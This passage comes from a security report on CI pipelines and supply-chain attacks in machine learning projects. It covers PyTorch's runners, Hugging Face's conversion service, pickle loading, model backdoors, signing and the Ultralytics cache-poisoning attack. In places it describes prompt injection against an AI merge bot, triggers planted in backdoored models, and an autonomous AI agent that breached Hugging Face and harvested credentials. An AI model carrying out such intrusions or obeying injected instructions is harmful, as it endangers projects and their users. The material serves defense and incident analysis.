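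These figures cannot show whether machine learning projects were more exposed than others, because the researchers chose organisations with generous bounties. They filed only dozens of reports from thousands of candidates, so they must have left most untested, and some of those machines may have had no credentials worth stealing.

Praetorian argues that AI companies are particularly vulnerable because many of their workflows need more computing power than GitHub's runners offer. Projects that need unusual machines also have a reason to connect their own, and machine learning projects need several kinds. TensorFlow used its vulnerable runner for Arm builds, and GitHub used its own to build operating system images.

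Central control over self-hosted runners can make a difference. The Apache Software Foundation, many of whose projects are unrelated to machine learning, permits these runners but advises against them. According to its *Self-hosted runners*, a project that wants one must ask the foundation's infrastructure team to set it up. At GitHub itself, by contrast, the default settings let a repository keep accepting outsiders' jobs for about five months.

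### What PyTorch protects, and from whom

A project that depends on volunteers has to test their code before accepting it, and PyTorch often needs scarce hardware for those tests. Contributors have to wait if maintainers approve every run. Letting regular contributors skip approval reduces the wait, but it allows more people to run code on the project's machines, including anyone who steals a regular contributor's account.

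PyTorch later documented its approach in a set of CI security principles, which *Document CI/CD security philosophy* added to its repository. People outside the project need approval before their workflows run because, PyTorch says, GPUs are "a lucrative target for resource misuse", for example by people who want free computing power. To limit the number of approvals, PyTorch writes, "we easily extend write permissions to the repository to regular contributors".

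Some PyTorch runners are still persistent, and PyTorch warns that code from one pull request may remain on them and affect the next. The project therefore keeps valuable assets off those machines. Only administrators and a merge bot can change the main and release branches, and the merge bot's jobs run on ephemeral runners. PyTorch also avoids using GitHub's repository secrets, because an intruder on a persistent runner could steal them.

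Releases have stricter rules:

- PyTorch builds and uploads release files only on ephemeral runners, and builds them from scratch without a shared cache.
- Upload jobs use a GitHub feature called deployment environments, which PyTorch has restricted to protected branches.
- The credentials for PyPI and for PyTorch's stable index are not in GitHub at all, so a person has to perform an extra step to publish.
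- PyTorch does not put binaries on its GitHub release pages, because anyone with write access could overwrite them.

These rules address much of what the researchers did. An intruder waiting on a test machine would never see a release build there. A script on a new branch could not obtain the upload credentials, because the branch would not be protected. The manual step protects the PyPI credentials even if someone takes over the whole GitHub organisation, but it does not protect the wheels, because the person publishing them would also publish any changes an attacker had already made.

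In January 2024, Stawinski criticized PyTorch for choosing other controls over the simplest fix, which was to require approval for all outside contributors. The published principles do include that approval, so this criticism is now out of date. They also go further than an approval rule, because they are based on the assumption that somebody will eventually get onto a test machine. But they have no rule about the permissions of job tokens, and the researchers needed those permissions for every step after the first machine. TensorFlow's read-only tokens are a better safeguard against those later steps.

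PyTorch's generosity with write access is harder to defend. A regular contributor with write access can push a branch and start workflows on persistent machines without approval. Branch protection prevents that person from changing the main code on their own, but it doesn't prevent them from occupying a runner and reading the tokens of other people's jobs. Granting write access this widely has in effect reduced the number of unknown people who can run code, but it has also increased the number of accounts worth stealing.

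To address stolen accounts, GitHub (2026) previewed rules in June that let administrators restrict who may start workflows and which events may start them. TechRepublic notes that anyone with write access can still start a workflow until an administrator sets such a rule. In July, GitHub announced a hold on suspicious runs, which covers cases where an attacker uses stolen credentials to push a malicious workflow. GitHub (2026) requires a collaborator to release such a run from a logged-in web session, so a stolen access token is not enough. But GitHub has not disclosed how it recognises a suspicious run or how often it misses one, so projects cannot plan around the hold's detection rate.

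### Approval for every outsider

GitHub's default rule had not changed as of July 2026, according to Tenki, a CI vendor. A project can extend the rule to all outside contributors by changing one setting, which Khan considers an obvious choice for any public repository with self-hosted runners. An attacker would then have to persuade a maintainer to approve the malicious run, perhaps by hiding the dangerous part in a large and otherwise useful change.

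The setting is free, but each approval takes a maintainer's time, and the setting works only if the maintainer reads the whole change, not just the new feature. GitHub deletes runs that have awaited approval for more than 30 days, according to its *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

In *mergedog*, the PyTorch developer ezyang (2026) describes how much work remains after a maintainer decides to accept an outsider's change. Someone has to press the approval button, come back hours later for the results, decide whether each failure is real, and sometimes send the change back for another round that takes days. One pull request had seven failed jobs, all unrelated to the contributor's change. Three failed because of network timeouts, one exceeded a 30-minute limit, and three hit a test that also failed on the main branch.

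mergedog hands much of this work to an AI model. Once a maintainer has approved a pull request, the program approves its workflow runs, waits for the results and asks the model to repair simple failures. ezyang limits the risk by tying trust to the exact code that the maintainer approved and the visible text on the page at that time. If anyone else adds a commit or a comment afterwards, the program stops. It also removes parts of the description that a reviewer could easily miss, such as collapsed text, because an outsider could use them to give the model instructions.

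This rule is stricter than GitHub's default, which trusts a person once their first change is merged. But the program also pushes the model's own commits, and those run on PyTorch's machines before a person has read them. Safety therefore depends on how carefully the maintainer read the original change and on whether the program has kept all other outside text from the model.

### Ephemeral runners

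With an ephemeral runner, the researchers' program would have disappeared before the scheduled job arrived with its write-enabled token. Ephemeral runners therefore prevent an attacker from using access to a test machine to capture such a token from a later job, without relying on anyone's judgement.

Ephemeral machines present the same difficulties with capacity, start-up requests and queues that made PyTorch's developers give them up. Some projects have since switched to them. In February 2026 the developers of FlashInfer, a library of GPU code for running language models, moved their release workflows from always-on AWS machines to ephemeral ones (yongwww, 2026, *ci*). According to PyTorch's instructions, the project has been moving jobs that ran directly on its AWS machines into containers. A container is quicker to replace than a whole machine, but it normally shares the machine's operating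 system kernel, so it separates jobs less strictly than a fresh virtual machine does.

An ephemeral runner can still expose whatever its job can reach. If the machine is inside a company network or has a cloud account attached, an attacker may need only a few minutes. Khan and Stawinski also developed ways to exploit ephemeral self-hosted runners in later research. Projects therefore need to restrict what each job can access.

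### GPU runners from GitHub

GitHub rents out runners with NVIDIA GPUs, which give projects fresh machines they don't have to maintain. *GitHub Actions*, a guide from NVIDIA's RAPIDS data science project, lists the typical price as a few cents a minute. GitHub's free tier does not include these runners.

At five cents a minute, ten one-hour jobs cost $30, so a large project that ran them for 50 pushes a day would pay $1,500 a day. RAPIDS advises projects to set a spending limit and not to run GPU tests on every pull request from every contributor. PyTorch would still have to find its AMD machines elsewhere.

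One way to save money is to run GPU tests on a pull request only when a maintainer labels it. WarpX, a plasma simulation program, does this for its tests on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs at the University of Oregon. The tests are optional before a merge, according to WarpX's *How to test a pull request on GPUs*, but run after every merge. A small project can afford this, but it may find some GPU faults only after accepting the change.

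Labels save GPU time, but they are a weak form of approval because they apply to a whole pull request rather than a single commit. Unless the project removes the label after every push or checks each commit separately, a contributor can wait for the label and then add code that nobody has reviewed.

### Copying a vetted change to an internal branch

NVIDIA avoids this problem with *copy-pr-bot*, which ties approval to a commit. The bot's stated purpose is to make sure that maintainers vet a contribution before workflows run on it. In projects that use it, GPU workflows start only when the bot puts new code on a specially named branch in the project's own repository, not when someone opens a pull request.

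NVIDIA's *CI/CD*, written for a library that converts large language models between formats, describes the procedure. If every commit in the pull request has a verified signature from an NVIDIA contributor, the bot automatically copies the code to the internal branch. Otherwise, an NVIDIA employee has to read the change and post a comment with the hash of the approved commit. The bot then copies that version, and the tests begin. If the contributor adds another commit, the tests do not run again until an employee approves the new hash.

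The hash closes a small gap that attackers could use. CCCL, NVIDIA's collection of basic GPU libraries, describes an older version of the procedure in which the maintainer's comment contained no hash, so a contributor could try to replace the code between the review and the comment. With a hash, the maintainer approves a particular version, and the bot can detect a different one.

This method takes more work to administer than GitHub's approval button. In OpenShell, another NVIDIA project, even employees have to sign their commits or wait for approval, and an outsider first needs a maintainer to vouch for them. The tests run on a copy of the pull request, so they could pass on an old version after the pull request has changed. OpenShell's *CI* describes an extra workflow that checks whether the copy is current before the project can merge anything. The expensive GPU tests also need a label.

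Copying a fork's code to an internal branch also removes the limits that GitHub places on jobs from forks, because code on an internal branch counts as the project's own. Unless the project separately restricts its tokens and secrets, mistakenly approving a copy can do more damage than mistakenly clicking GitHub's approval button. The copy may also contain a changed workflow file, so the reviewer has to read that too.

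The machines must also reject jobs that bypass the bot. Otherwise, even with the bot installed, an outsider could do what Khan did at GitHub, by adding a workflow that starts on an ordinary pull request and requests the project's GPU machines. Praetorian recommends placing self-hosted runners in a group that accepts only named workflows from a protected branch.

### Testing on the hardware makers' own machines

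PyTorch is also trying to move some testing out of its repository. PyTorch's *Introducing Cross-Repository CI Relay* describes a service that notifies other repositories when someone opens a pull request or pushes a commit to PyTorch. Companies such as AMD, Intel and Qualcomm can then test the change with their own hardware and workflows, and send the results to PyTorch's dashboard.

An attacker who took over one of these machines would not find PyTorch's job tokens on it. But the hardware maker would still be running strangers' code, and would need its own approvals or disposable machines to protect its credentials. PyTorch plans several levels of integration, including tests that start when a PyTorch maintainer adds a label and, for the most important hardware, tests that every pull request must pass. Its documentation lists only the first level as available, and at that level the results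 do not appear on the pull request.

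## Workflows that train, convert and publish models

Some projects use CI pipelines to release trained models, which consist mainly of a file of numbers called weights. Reviewers have much less to read than they do with PyTorch and TensorFlow, which release software with readable source code. Outsiders also have more ways to influence the result, because the weights depend on the training data and often on an earlier model.

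### From a dataset to a published model

Suppose a small team maintains a model that recognises plant diseases in photographs. Farmers keep sending new photographs, and the team retrains the model every week. A scheduled workflow could do this in five steps:

| Step | What comes from outside | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start a GPU machine | Machine image and GPU drivers | Key for the GPU cloud |
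| 2. Fetch the data | Farmers' photographs; public datasets, sometimes with their own loading scripts | Key for the data storage |
| 3. Train the model | Training libraries and their dependencies; a pretrained model to start from | Login for the experiment tracker, a service that records the settings and results of each run |
| 4. Evaluate it | Test photographs and evaluation libraries | The same tracker login |
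| 5. Publish it | The upload program | Write token for the model registry, a server that stores the versions of a model |

If one job performs all five steps, any library, loading script or pretrained model that runs code may be able to read all four credentials. As with wheels, a separate publishing job would protect the registry token but not the model.

*Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz) describes a Hugging Face option, `trust_remote_code`, that lets a program download and run outside code when it loads a model. Developers often leave it switched on. An attacker could also register a name that a legitimate model used to have, and a workflow that still used the old name would then download the attacker's model.

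Publishing a model can also put it straight into use. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that analyses the sentiment of YouTube comments. Its GitHub workflow runs a script that moves a chosen version of the model to the registry's "Production" stage, so anyone who could change that script could choose the production model.

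### How many projects do this on GitHub

Developers call this kind of automation MLOps. *A Preliminary Investigation of MLOps Practices in GitHub* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2022), an early study, looked for it in 2,516 repositories whose descriptions or topics mentioned machine learning. Only 155 used GitHub Actions. Most of those were not machine learning projects, and nearly all the others were libraries, which the study excluded as ordinary software. The only application, the text recognition program Tesseract, used its workflows for testing and benchmarking, not for training.

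The researchers also looked for CML, a command-line tool that adds machine learning tasks to CI pipelines. It can post a model's test results under a pull request, or start a cloud machine and connect it as a self-hosted runner. They found CML workflows in 29 repositories. Of these, 24 were trials of the tool, two were teaching material and three were small projects. One trial repository uploaded a container image to AWS whenever a comment on an issue or pull request contained a certain word. On a public repository, a stranger could start such a workflow unless it checked who wrote the comment.

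Zampetti and colleagues' newer count is also low. Of 969 Python projects that used at least one of eight popular MLOps frameworks, only 24 (2.5%) ran a framework in a GitHub workflow. The two studies selected their projects differently, so they do not show a trend. Neither covers private repositories, where Calefato and colleagues suspect much of this work happens. The newer study would also miss a workflow that trained a model without any of the eight frameworks.

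Few public projects seem to train models in their own GitHub workflows. But many publish through the same hub, so a weakness in the hub's automation can affect thousands of publishers at once.

### Why loading a model can run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Some of these instructions make the loading program call a named function with given arguments. Model files normally use them to rebuild arrays of weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. The program calls the function while loading the file, so checking the loaded model afterward can't prevent the attack.

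PyTorch's restricted loading mode, now the default, permits only a limited set of functions. Some honest publishers' models need functions it blocks, so users sometimes have to turn it off. *ShadowPickle* (2026) gives Ultralytics' image recognition models as an example. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports vulnerabilities in the safe loading mode of Keras, another machine learning library, and in Hugging Face's scanning of uploaded models.

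Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the arrays' values.

### The conversion service on Hugging Face

Many models on the hub were already stored as pickle files when the safer safetensors format was introduced, so Hugging Face offered a service to convert them. Any user could enter the name of a public repository, even without any rights in it. The service downloaded the PyTorch file, loaded it and saved the weights as safetensors. An official account called SFconvertbot then opened a pull request offering the new file to the repository's owner.

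The service had to load an unsafe file before converting it. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues had already reported this danger in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023), their audit of the format for the security company Trail of Bits. They found that the conversion script loaded pickle files without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code on whichever machine converted it. They recommended adding a warning in the short term, and later either restricting loading or removing the script. They left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its hub.

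In February 2024, nine months after the audit, the AI security company HiddenLayer showed that the hosted conversion service used the same unsafe loading code as the conversion script. According to its report, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, the script by then asked people to confirm a safety warning when they ran it from the command line. Such a warning does not help when a server converts models automatically.

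HiddenLayer's researchers added harmless code to a well-known image model and first tested it on their own copy of Hugging Face's conversion service. The code ran, but the conversion failed because the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. The service compared the sizes after loading the model, so the model's code could disable the check. Once the researchers had added code to do this, Hugging Face's live service converted the model and opened a pull request. They also made the service contact their own server, which showed that code in a model could send data out.

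The bot's access token was in an environment variable in the same container. HiddenLayer did not take it, but an attacker could have used it to open pull requests in the bot's name on any repository on the platform. The attacker could not have merged them with the token, so each repository's owner would still have had to accept the altered model.

HiddenLayer argued that many owners would have accepted a malicious change from the official bot because they trusted it. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google had merged one of its pull requests into an image model with more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, but had rejected another pull request that changed only the description. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model. These figures indicate how far a malicious change could have spread, but they do not measure how many people received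 one.

An attacker might not have needed the token. The service ran in a Hugging Face Space, a hosted container for applications, and stayed up between users, much as PyTorch's persistent runners stayed up between jobs. The researchers changed a running program in their own Space and found that the change survived a page reload. Code from one model could therefore probably have altered the models that other people converted later on the live service. Owners would then have received a tampered file from the real bot after a real request. People who converted private repositories also had to supply their own tokens, which an intruder could have used to enter those repositories directly.

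HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publication to give it a chance to shut the service down or add safeguards, but reports no fix. Hugging Face's profile page for the bot still listed the conversion Space as running in November 2024, but that doesn't show whether the company had made it safer by then. Under PyTorch's current default, the same loading call would reject HiddenLayer's model, unless the service used an older PyTorch version or turned the restriction off.

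The safest design would have kept the bot's token out of the container that loaded the models. A new disposable container could have converted each file, and a separate program that never loaded pickle files could have opened the pull request. An attacker could still have returned false weights for their own model, but could not have reached the token or other people's conversions.

### Known attacks on the hub

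There is no public evidence that anyone used the conversion service maliciously, but intruders have attacked other parts of Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported in 2024 that the company suspected someone had accessed some Spaces' secrets.

In a more serious intrusion in July 2026, an attacker used a dataset to exploit two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). One was in a loader that ran code supplied with datasets, and the other was in the handling of a configuration file. The attacker's code ran on a processing machine, took control of the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack, with many thousands of separate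 actions.

The attacker reached some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or Spaces, and found no problems when it checked its own packages and container images. It closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. HiddenLayer had already demonstrated the danger with a model, and this attacker exploited it with a dataset. In both cases, the service ran code from an uploaded file on a machine where that code could reach valuable credentials.

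Attackers also upload malicious models. HiddenLayer found malicious code in a trending Hugging Face repository that had more than 200,000 downloads in a day. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a flagged model that tried to give a remote machine control of the user's computer. That model and many of the other flagged models appeared to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them rather than criminals.

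### Changing a model through a dependency

Malicious code that runs system commands or contacts a server leaves traces that security tools can look for. In a paper presented at the MLSys conference in 2025, Gao and colleagues ask what an attacker could do without leaving such traces. They assume the attacker has already put code into a package that a machine learning service depends on. The code only changes how the model behaves, without making suspicious system calls or sending unusual traffic.

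All the packages in a Python program share the same memory, so when the program imports a package, that package's start-up code can replace functions in other packages, including PyTorch. Later calls to those functions run the replacements. A function can also change variables in the code that called it, even those it never received as inputs.

Gao and colleagues sketch several examples in code. In one, a dependency replaces an image library's method for shrinking pictures with a less secure one of the same name. An attacker can then prepare a picture whose content changes when it is shrunk for the model. In another, the dependency replaces the model's prediction function so that certain values in a few pixels produce an answer the attacker chose. For a language model, the dependency could add instructions to the user's text after the service's filters have checked it.

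An attacker could even hide stolen weights in the model's normal output. If the model generates images, each colour value can carry one hidden bit without a visible difference. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel can therefore hold 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 bits, or about 24 KB. A 1 GB model would need roughly 40,000 such pictures, which is slow but feasible on a busy service.

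These examples target models in use and do not change the stored weights. In a training workflow, a malicious dependency would have the same access to the program's memory and could alter the weights before the job saved them. The workflow would then publish the altered model as its own output.

The examples show that Python permits these changes, but the researchers did not attack a deployed service or test whether existing scanners would catch their code. Their claim that a few Python tricks bypass all existing safeguards therefore goes beyond their evidence. An attacker who controls a dependency can also steal credentials directly, so the main advantage of the new method is that it may stay unnoticed for longer. The closest real case they cite, an insider's sabotage of an AI project at ByteDance, did not require a malicious outside package.

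One proposed defense is to scan every dependency for code that changes other packages and have machine learning experts review the results. This seems practical because packages reportedly rarely change one another. Checking the program while it runs is less promising because the malicious package can also replace the check.

Such reviews take a lot of work for large machine learning packages. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's Transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a widely used package for web requests. To see whether machine learning developers take extra care to match this risk, they used two language models to search for discussion of supply-chain safeguards in 549,635 issues and pull requests from 50 popular deep learning projects and 302,033 from 50 popular Linux projects.

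The results were similar for both groups. Safeguards came up in 1.4% of PyTorch's issues and pull requests, 1.8% of TensorFlow's and 3.1% of Transformers'. The most widely discussed safeguard was pinning versions, usually to keep results reproducible rather than to stop attackers. Each of the 50 machine learning projects had fewer than ten discussions about reserving package names in advance, the precaution that would have prevented the torchtriton attack.

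These percentages are a rough measure of how much developers care about security. In a manual check of 200 pull requests, the method found nearly all the relevant ones, but about a fifth of those it flagged were irrelevant. Among the machine learning projects, a Microsoft course for beginners had the highest percentage, at 14%, but it is not necessarily the most secure. PyTorch's percentage is low but still represents 1,668 issues and pull requests. The comparison gives no evidence that machine learning projects discuss these safeguards more than other projects do, and it doesn't measure whose pipelines are safer.

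### Reviewing a change to the weights

A reviewer can read a ten-line change to source code, but retraining can change almost all of the millions or billions of weights in a model file. As HiddenLayer notes, people cannot read these files, so only a program can compare two versions. The comparison can show that the weights have changed, but not whether the changes came from new training data or from an attacker.

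Conversion should not change a model's weights, so an owner who receives a pull request from a conversion bot can load the old file in restricted mode and compare every number with the new one. A difference would reveal a tampered conversion. This check does not work after retraining, because there is no correct file to compare with. Repeating the training is expensive and often produces slightly different weights, even when nobody has interfered.

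Evaluation helps only with behaviour that the tests cover. A model with a backdoor can perform normally until its input contains a trigger known to the attacker, such as a small mark on a photograph. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that this behaviour looks like any of the model's other abilities until the trigger appears, and that neither safetensors nor current scanners address it. In the plant disease example, the altered model could pass every weekly test and still call a diseased leaf healthy whenever the photograph contained the mark.

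### What model signing proves

Signing lets users check that a model has not changed since its publisher signed it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program hashes each file in the model and records the hashes in a list called a manifest, which the publisher signs. Users can then check the signature and compare the files' hashes with those in the manifest.

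*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) introduced the Open Source Security Foundation's common standard for signing models. The standard works with any model format, and publishers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a public signing service also used for ordinary software. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also lists Google's model hub, Kaggle, among the standard's adopters.

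A valid signature shows who signed a model's files and that the files have not changed since. If an attacker replaced a signed model on a hub, users who checked the signature would notice, provided they knew whose signature to expect. Otherwise, the attacker could validly sign the malicious copy with their own key and it would pass the check.

A publisher's valid signature does not show that the training was clean, because a bad dataset or dependency may have altered the weights before the workflow signed them. An attacker who controls the signing step can also get a valid signature. Meiklejohn et al. (2025), in *Position*, suggest that publishers should also be able to prove certain facts about their datasets. Such proofs could give users more information about how a publisher made a model, but they would not rule out hidden behaviour.

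Converting a pickle file to safetensors produces a file with a different hash, so the original signature does not cover the new file. Either the owner has to compare the two files' weights and sign the new one, or users have to trust the conversion service.

Signed weights can also run in altered software. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker uploading an unmodified model with altered code around it. A signature can reveal this attack if the original manifest covers that code as well as the weights. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image generators that changes the source of random numbers and leaves the weights identical to the official release. The model's signature cannot reveal this attack if the random number generator comes from a separately installed package, which needs its own protection.

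## Ultralytics, December 2024: from a pull request to a malicious release

On 4 December 2024, an attacker used the release workflow of Ultralytics, a computer vision company, to publish a cryptocurrency miner on PyPI. The workflow gave the malicious files valid signatures. The company's library, also called ultralytics, uses a family of models called YOLO to find and label objects in pictures. It had about 68 million downloads, according to the conference talk *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025). William Woodruff, an engineer at Trail of Bits who had worked on PyPI's signing system, publicly reconstructed the attack within days and later used it as the talk's case study.

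### A branch name inside a command

Ultralytics automated much of its repository maintenance. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports 11 workflows that together ran tens of jobs an hour. One formatted contributors' code and pushed the result back. Pushing requires write access, so the workflow used pull_request_target, the privileged trigger. The formatting steps were in a shared action in a separate Ultralytics repository.

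Before pushing, the action fetched the contributor's branch by name and inserted that name directly into a shell command. When a workflow file contains a placeholder for the branch name, GitHub replaces it with the actual name and then passes the finished line to the shell, a program that runs text as commands. The shell cannot distinguish the maintainer's part of the line from the contributor's. With a branch name like fix-image-loading, the command works as intended, but some punctuation marks start a new command in a shell, and Git allows many of them in branch names. A contributor can therefore carry out script injection by choosing a branch name that the shell partly executes.

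Woodruff showed that putting quotation marks around the placeholder does not help, because the outsider's text can contain a closing quotation mark. The safe method is to store the text in an environment variable and refer to the variable in the command. The shell then parses the command before it fills in the value, so it treats the value as data.

The attack did not require the formatting job to run any file from the pull request, so a maintainer who checked the workflow only for that better-known mistake would have missed the problem.

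### A fixed fault returns after ten days

Adnan Khan, one of the two researchers who had broken into PyTorch's test machines, reported an injection vulnerability in the same shared action on 14 August 2024. Ultralytics released a fix that day in version 0.0.3. The public advisory, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, recommended using environment variables and rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10. Ten days later, version 0.0.24 reintroduced it, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

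The fault may have returned because Ultralytics had gone through 21 version numbers in ten days, which leaves little time for careful review. The advisory probably also gave false reassurance, since anyone who compared version numbers would have assumed that 0.0.24 included the fix from 0.0.3. Woodruff concluded that the maintainers had added no checks after the first report. The reintroduced fault remained for more than three months. A scanner that examines every workflow change could have caught it when it returned, and Snyk's researchers had started a public one in June.

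### How the cache carried the attacker's files into a release

On 3 December, someone began experimenting with the attack from one GitHub account. The next day, a second account opened two pull requests whose branch names contained commands to download and run a script. The attacker later deleted the scripts, but GitGuardian reports in *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* that it recovered one from its own archive of GitHub activity. The recovered script was a copy of a demonstration Khan had published. GitGuardian believes the first pull request succeeded and the attacker never used the second.

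According to Woodruff, the script could take four credentials from the formatting job: the job token, a personal access token for the project's bot account, a PyPI token, and the credential for GitHub's cache. The attacker used the cache credential to get malicious files into the release.

A workflow saves a cache entry under a key, and a later run uses that key to retrieve it. The key often includes a hash of the project's dependency list, so changing the list creates a new entry. Unlike a commit hash, the key does not protect the contents, because GitHub does not check that the files in a cache entry match its key. In an attack called cache poisoning, a job with the cache credential stores malicious files under a key that a later job will request. The later job then unpacks the files and continues as if an earlier trusted run had saved them.

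GitHub restricts access to cache entries by branch. A run can restore entries from its own branch and the default branch, but not from an unrelated one, so an ordinary pull request from a fork cannot poison a release. But a pull_request_target run counts as a run on the default branch, and at the time it could save entries that every other workflow in the project could restore.

Khan (2024) had warned about this in May in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*. GitHub gives every job the cache credential, even a job with a read-only token and no secrets. Some maintainers had restricted a workflow in this way and considered it safe to run strangers' code there. Khan used the cache to get from such a workflow to the deployment credentials for the website of Angular, a web framework. He found similar routes in Temporian, a Google library for preparing time-series data, and in a project of the security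 company Chainguard, where the release workflow had access to a signing key. GitHub replied that the cache was working as intended.

Ultralytics' release workflow restored a cache of Python packages to save time. Poisoned files in that cache altered the library during the build, so the cryptocurrency miner was in the finished package but never in the public repository.

The release job ran only if Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive, had started it. Woodruff found that the bot account had removed this check from the workflow and then pushed a change that started a release. He presumes that the attacker controlled the bot with its stolen token, and Khan concluded the same. The attacker could instead have waited for Jocher's next release, which would have restored the same cache.

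### Four malicious versions

Version 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI 78 minutes after the first malicious pull request. It mined the cryptocurrency Monero whenever a program created a YOLO model, according to OSV's *A number of releases of ultralytics contained malicious crypto miner software* (2024).

Mining takes a lot of processor time, which made the attack easy to notice. Google Colab, a service for running Python in a browser, automatically blocked some users for mining, and the first complaint came within three hours. By the next morning, other users had reported that their processors were running at 100% and that the package on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub.

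Ultralytics responded by releasing version 8.3.42. Jocher started that release himself, but the build again used the poisoned cache, so people who updated to remove the miner installed it a second time.

| Version | Uploaded (UTC) | Time on PyPI | Route to PyPI | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Release workflow, started by the bot account | Valid |
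| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 h | Release workflow, started by Jocher | Valid |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | Direct upload with a stolen token | None |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | Direct upload with a stolen token | None |

The attacker published the last two versions with an old PyPI token, without using the project's CI pipeline. Ultralytics had kept the token among its secrets although its release workflow no longer needed one. The maintainers fixed the injection fault after the first wave but did not revoke the token, so it still worked a day and a half later. Khan wrote in the project's public discussion that Ultralytics should assume every secret was compromised, and that he was shocked it had not done so immediately.

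### Trusted publishing

The old token was unnecessary because Ultralytics had switched to trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived identity that GitHub issues to a named workflow:

1. A maintainer registers on PyPI which repository and workflow file may publish the project. The maintainer can also require a particular deployment environment.
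2. When the workflow runs, its job asks GitHub for a signed identity token, which names the repository and the workflow.
3. The job sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the registration.
4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that expires within 15 minutes.

A stolen upload token works for only minutes. But PyPI checks which workflow is publishing and does not check what ran inside it, so an attacker who can run code in the publishing job can publish. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that weaknesses in a registered workflow "can be equivalent to credential compromise". It also notes that GitHub refuses identity tokens to ordinary fork pull requests but not to pull_request_target runs.

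The same document recommends building and uploading in separate jobs. That would not have protected Ultralytics from the first wave, because the build job could still have restored the poisoned cache and passed an infected package to the upload job.

### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement of which repository and workflow produced a file. PyPI (2024) announced support for attestations on 14 November, less than three weeks before the attack. Projects that used trusted publishing with the official upload action, including Ultralytics, got them automatically. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) presented them as an improvement on the older PGP signatures, which PyPI had already stopped supporting.

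Attestations don't require a maintainer to keep a private key safe for years, as PGP signatures do, because the publishing job creates a new key pair for each use. The job sends the public key and its GitHub identity token to Sigstore, the signing service that some model publishers also use. Sigstore checks the identity and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow. The job then signs the package file and can discard the private key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and PyPI checks the attestation before accepting it.

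Anyone can check whether a file on PyPI is the one the workflow signed, which exposes tampering on the index or a mirror. Users can also notice when a project's releases start coming from a different repository.

The miner was already in the package when Ultralytics' workflow signed it. The attestation was accurate, since the project's own workflow had produced the file from the stated commit. Khan had written in May that cache poisoning could produce a tampered file with signed provenance. Someone inspecting an attestation can check whether the workflow file calls a dubious action, but cannot see what was in the cache on the day of the build.

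### What the records showed investigators

The attestations did not stop the miner, but they made the attack much easier to reconstruct. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, they showed that the first two malicious versions came from the usual workflow, not from someone with a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the repository or in something the build used. The attestations also identified the exact commit, which did not contain the miner, and their signed timestamps helped Woodruff confirm that the cache was the source.

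The other two versions had no attestations, and there was no activity in the repository when they appeared, which suggests that someone uploaded them directly with a token. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* attributes the first wave to a stored token as well, but PyPI's records contradict that.

Investigators were also lucky that the attacker did not use only the stolen token from the start, because the only sign in the attestation system would then have been missing entries. The attacker deleted scripts and branches but could not delete the first wave's entries from Sigstore's public log. The second wave left no such entries, so Woodruff had to combine public and private records to reconstruct it.

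### The claim that PyPI's signing had failed

In his security advisory, Jocher called the incident a sophisticated attack that had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports Woodruff's reply that the attacker had bypassed nothing, because the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had correctly verified them. Woodruff also disputed that the attack was sophisticated, since it combined a ready-made script with a kind of fault that researchers had documented publicly since at least 2021. PyPI also stated in its analysis, "No security flaw in PyPI was used to execute this attack."

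Woodruff and PyPI are clearly right about the first wave. Jocher's complaint is slightly stronger for the second, though he did not distinguish between them. In the second wave, PyPI accepted two unsigned files for a project whose recent releases had all come from a registered workflow with attestations. PyPI allows this because attestations are optional and some projects need API tokens as well as trusted publishing, which does not work on every platform. Revoking the token was also Ultralytics' job. But the missing attestations were a strong warning sign, and installers did not check for them. PyPI acknowledged this when it wrote that such attacks would become less effective once tools recorded where a project's files normally came from.

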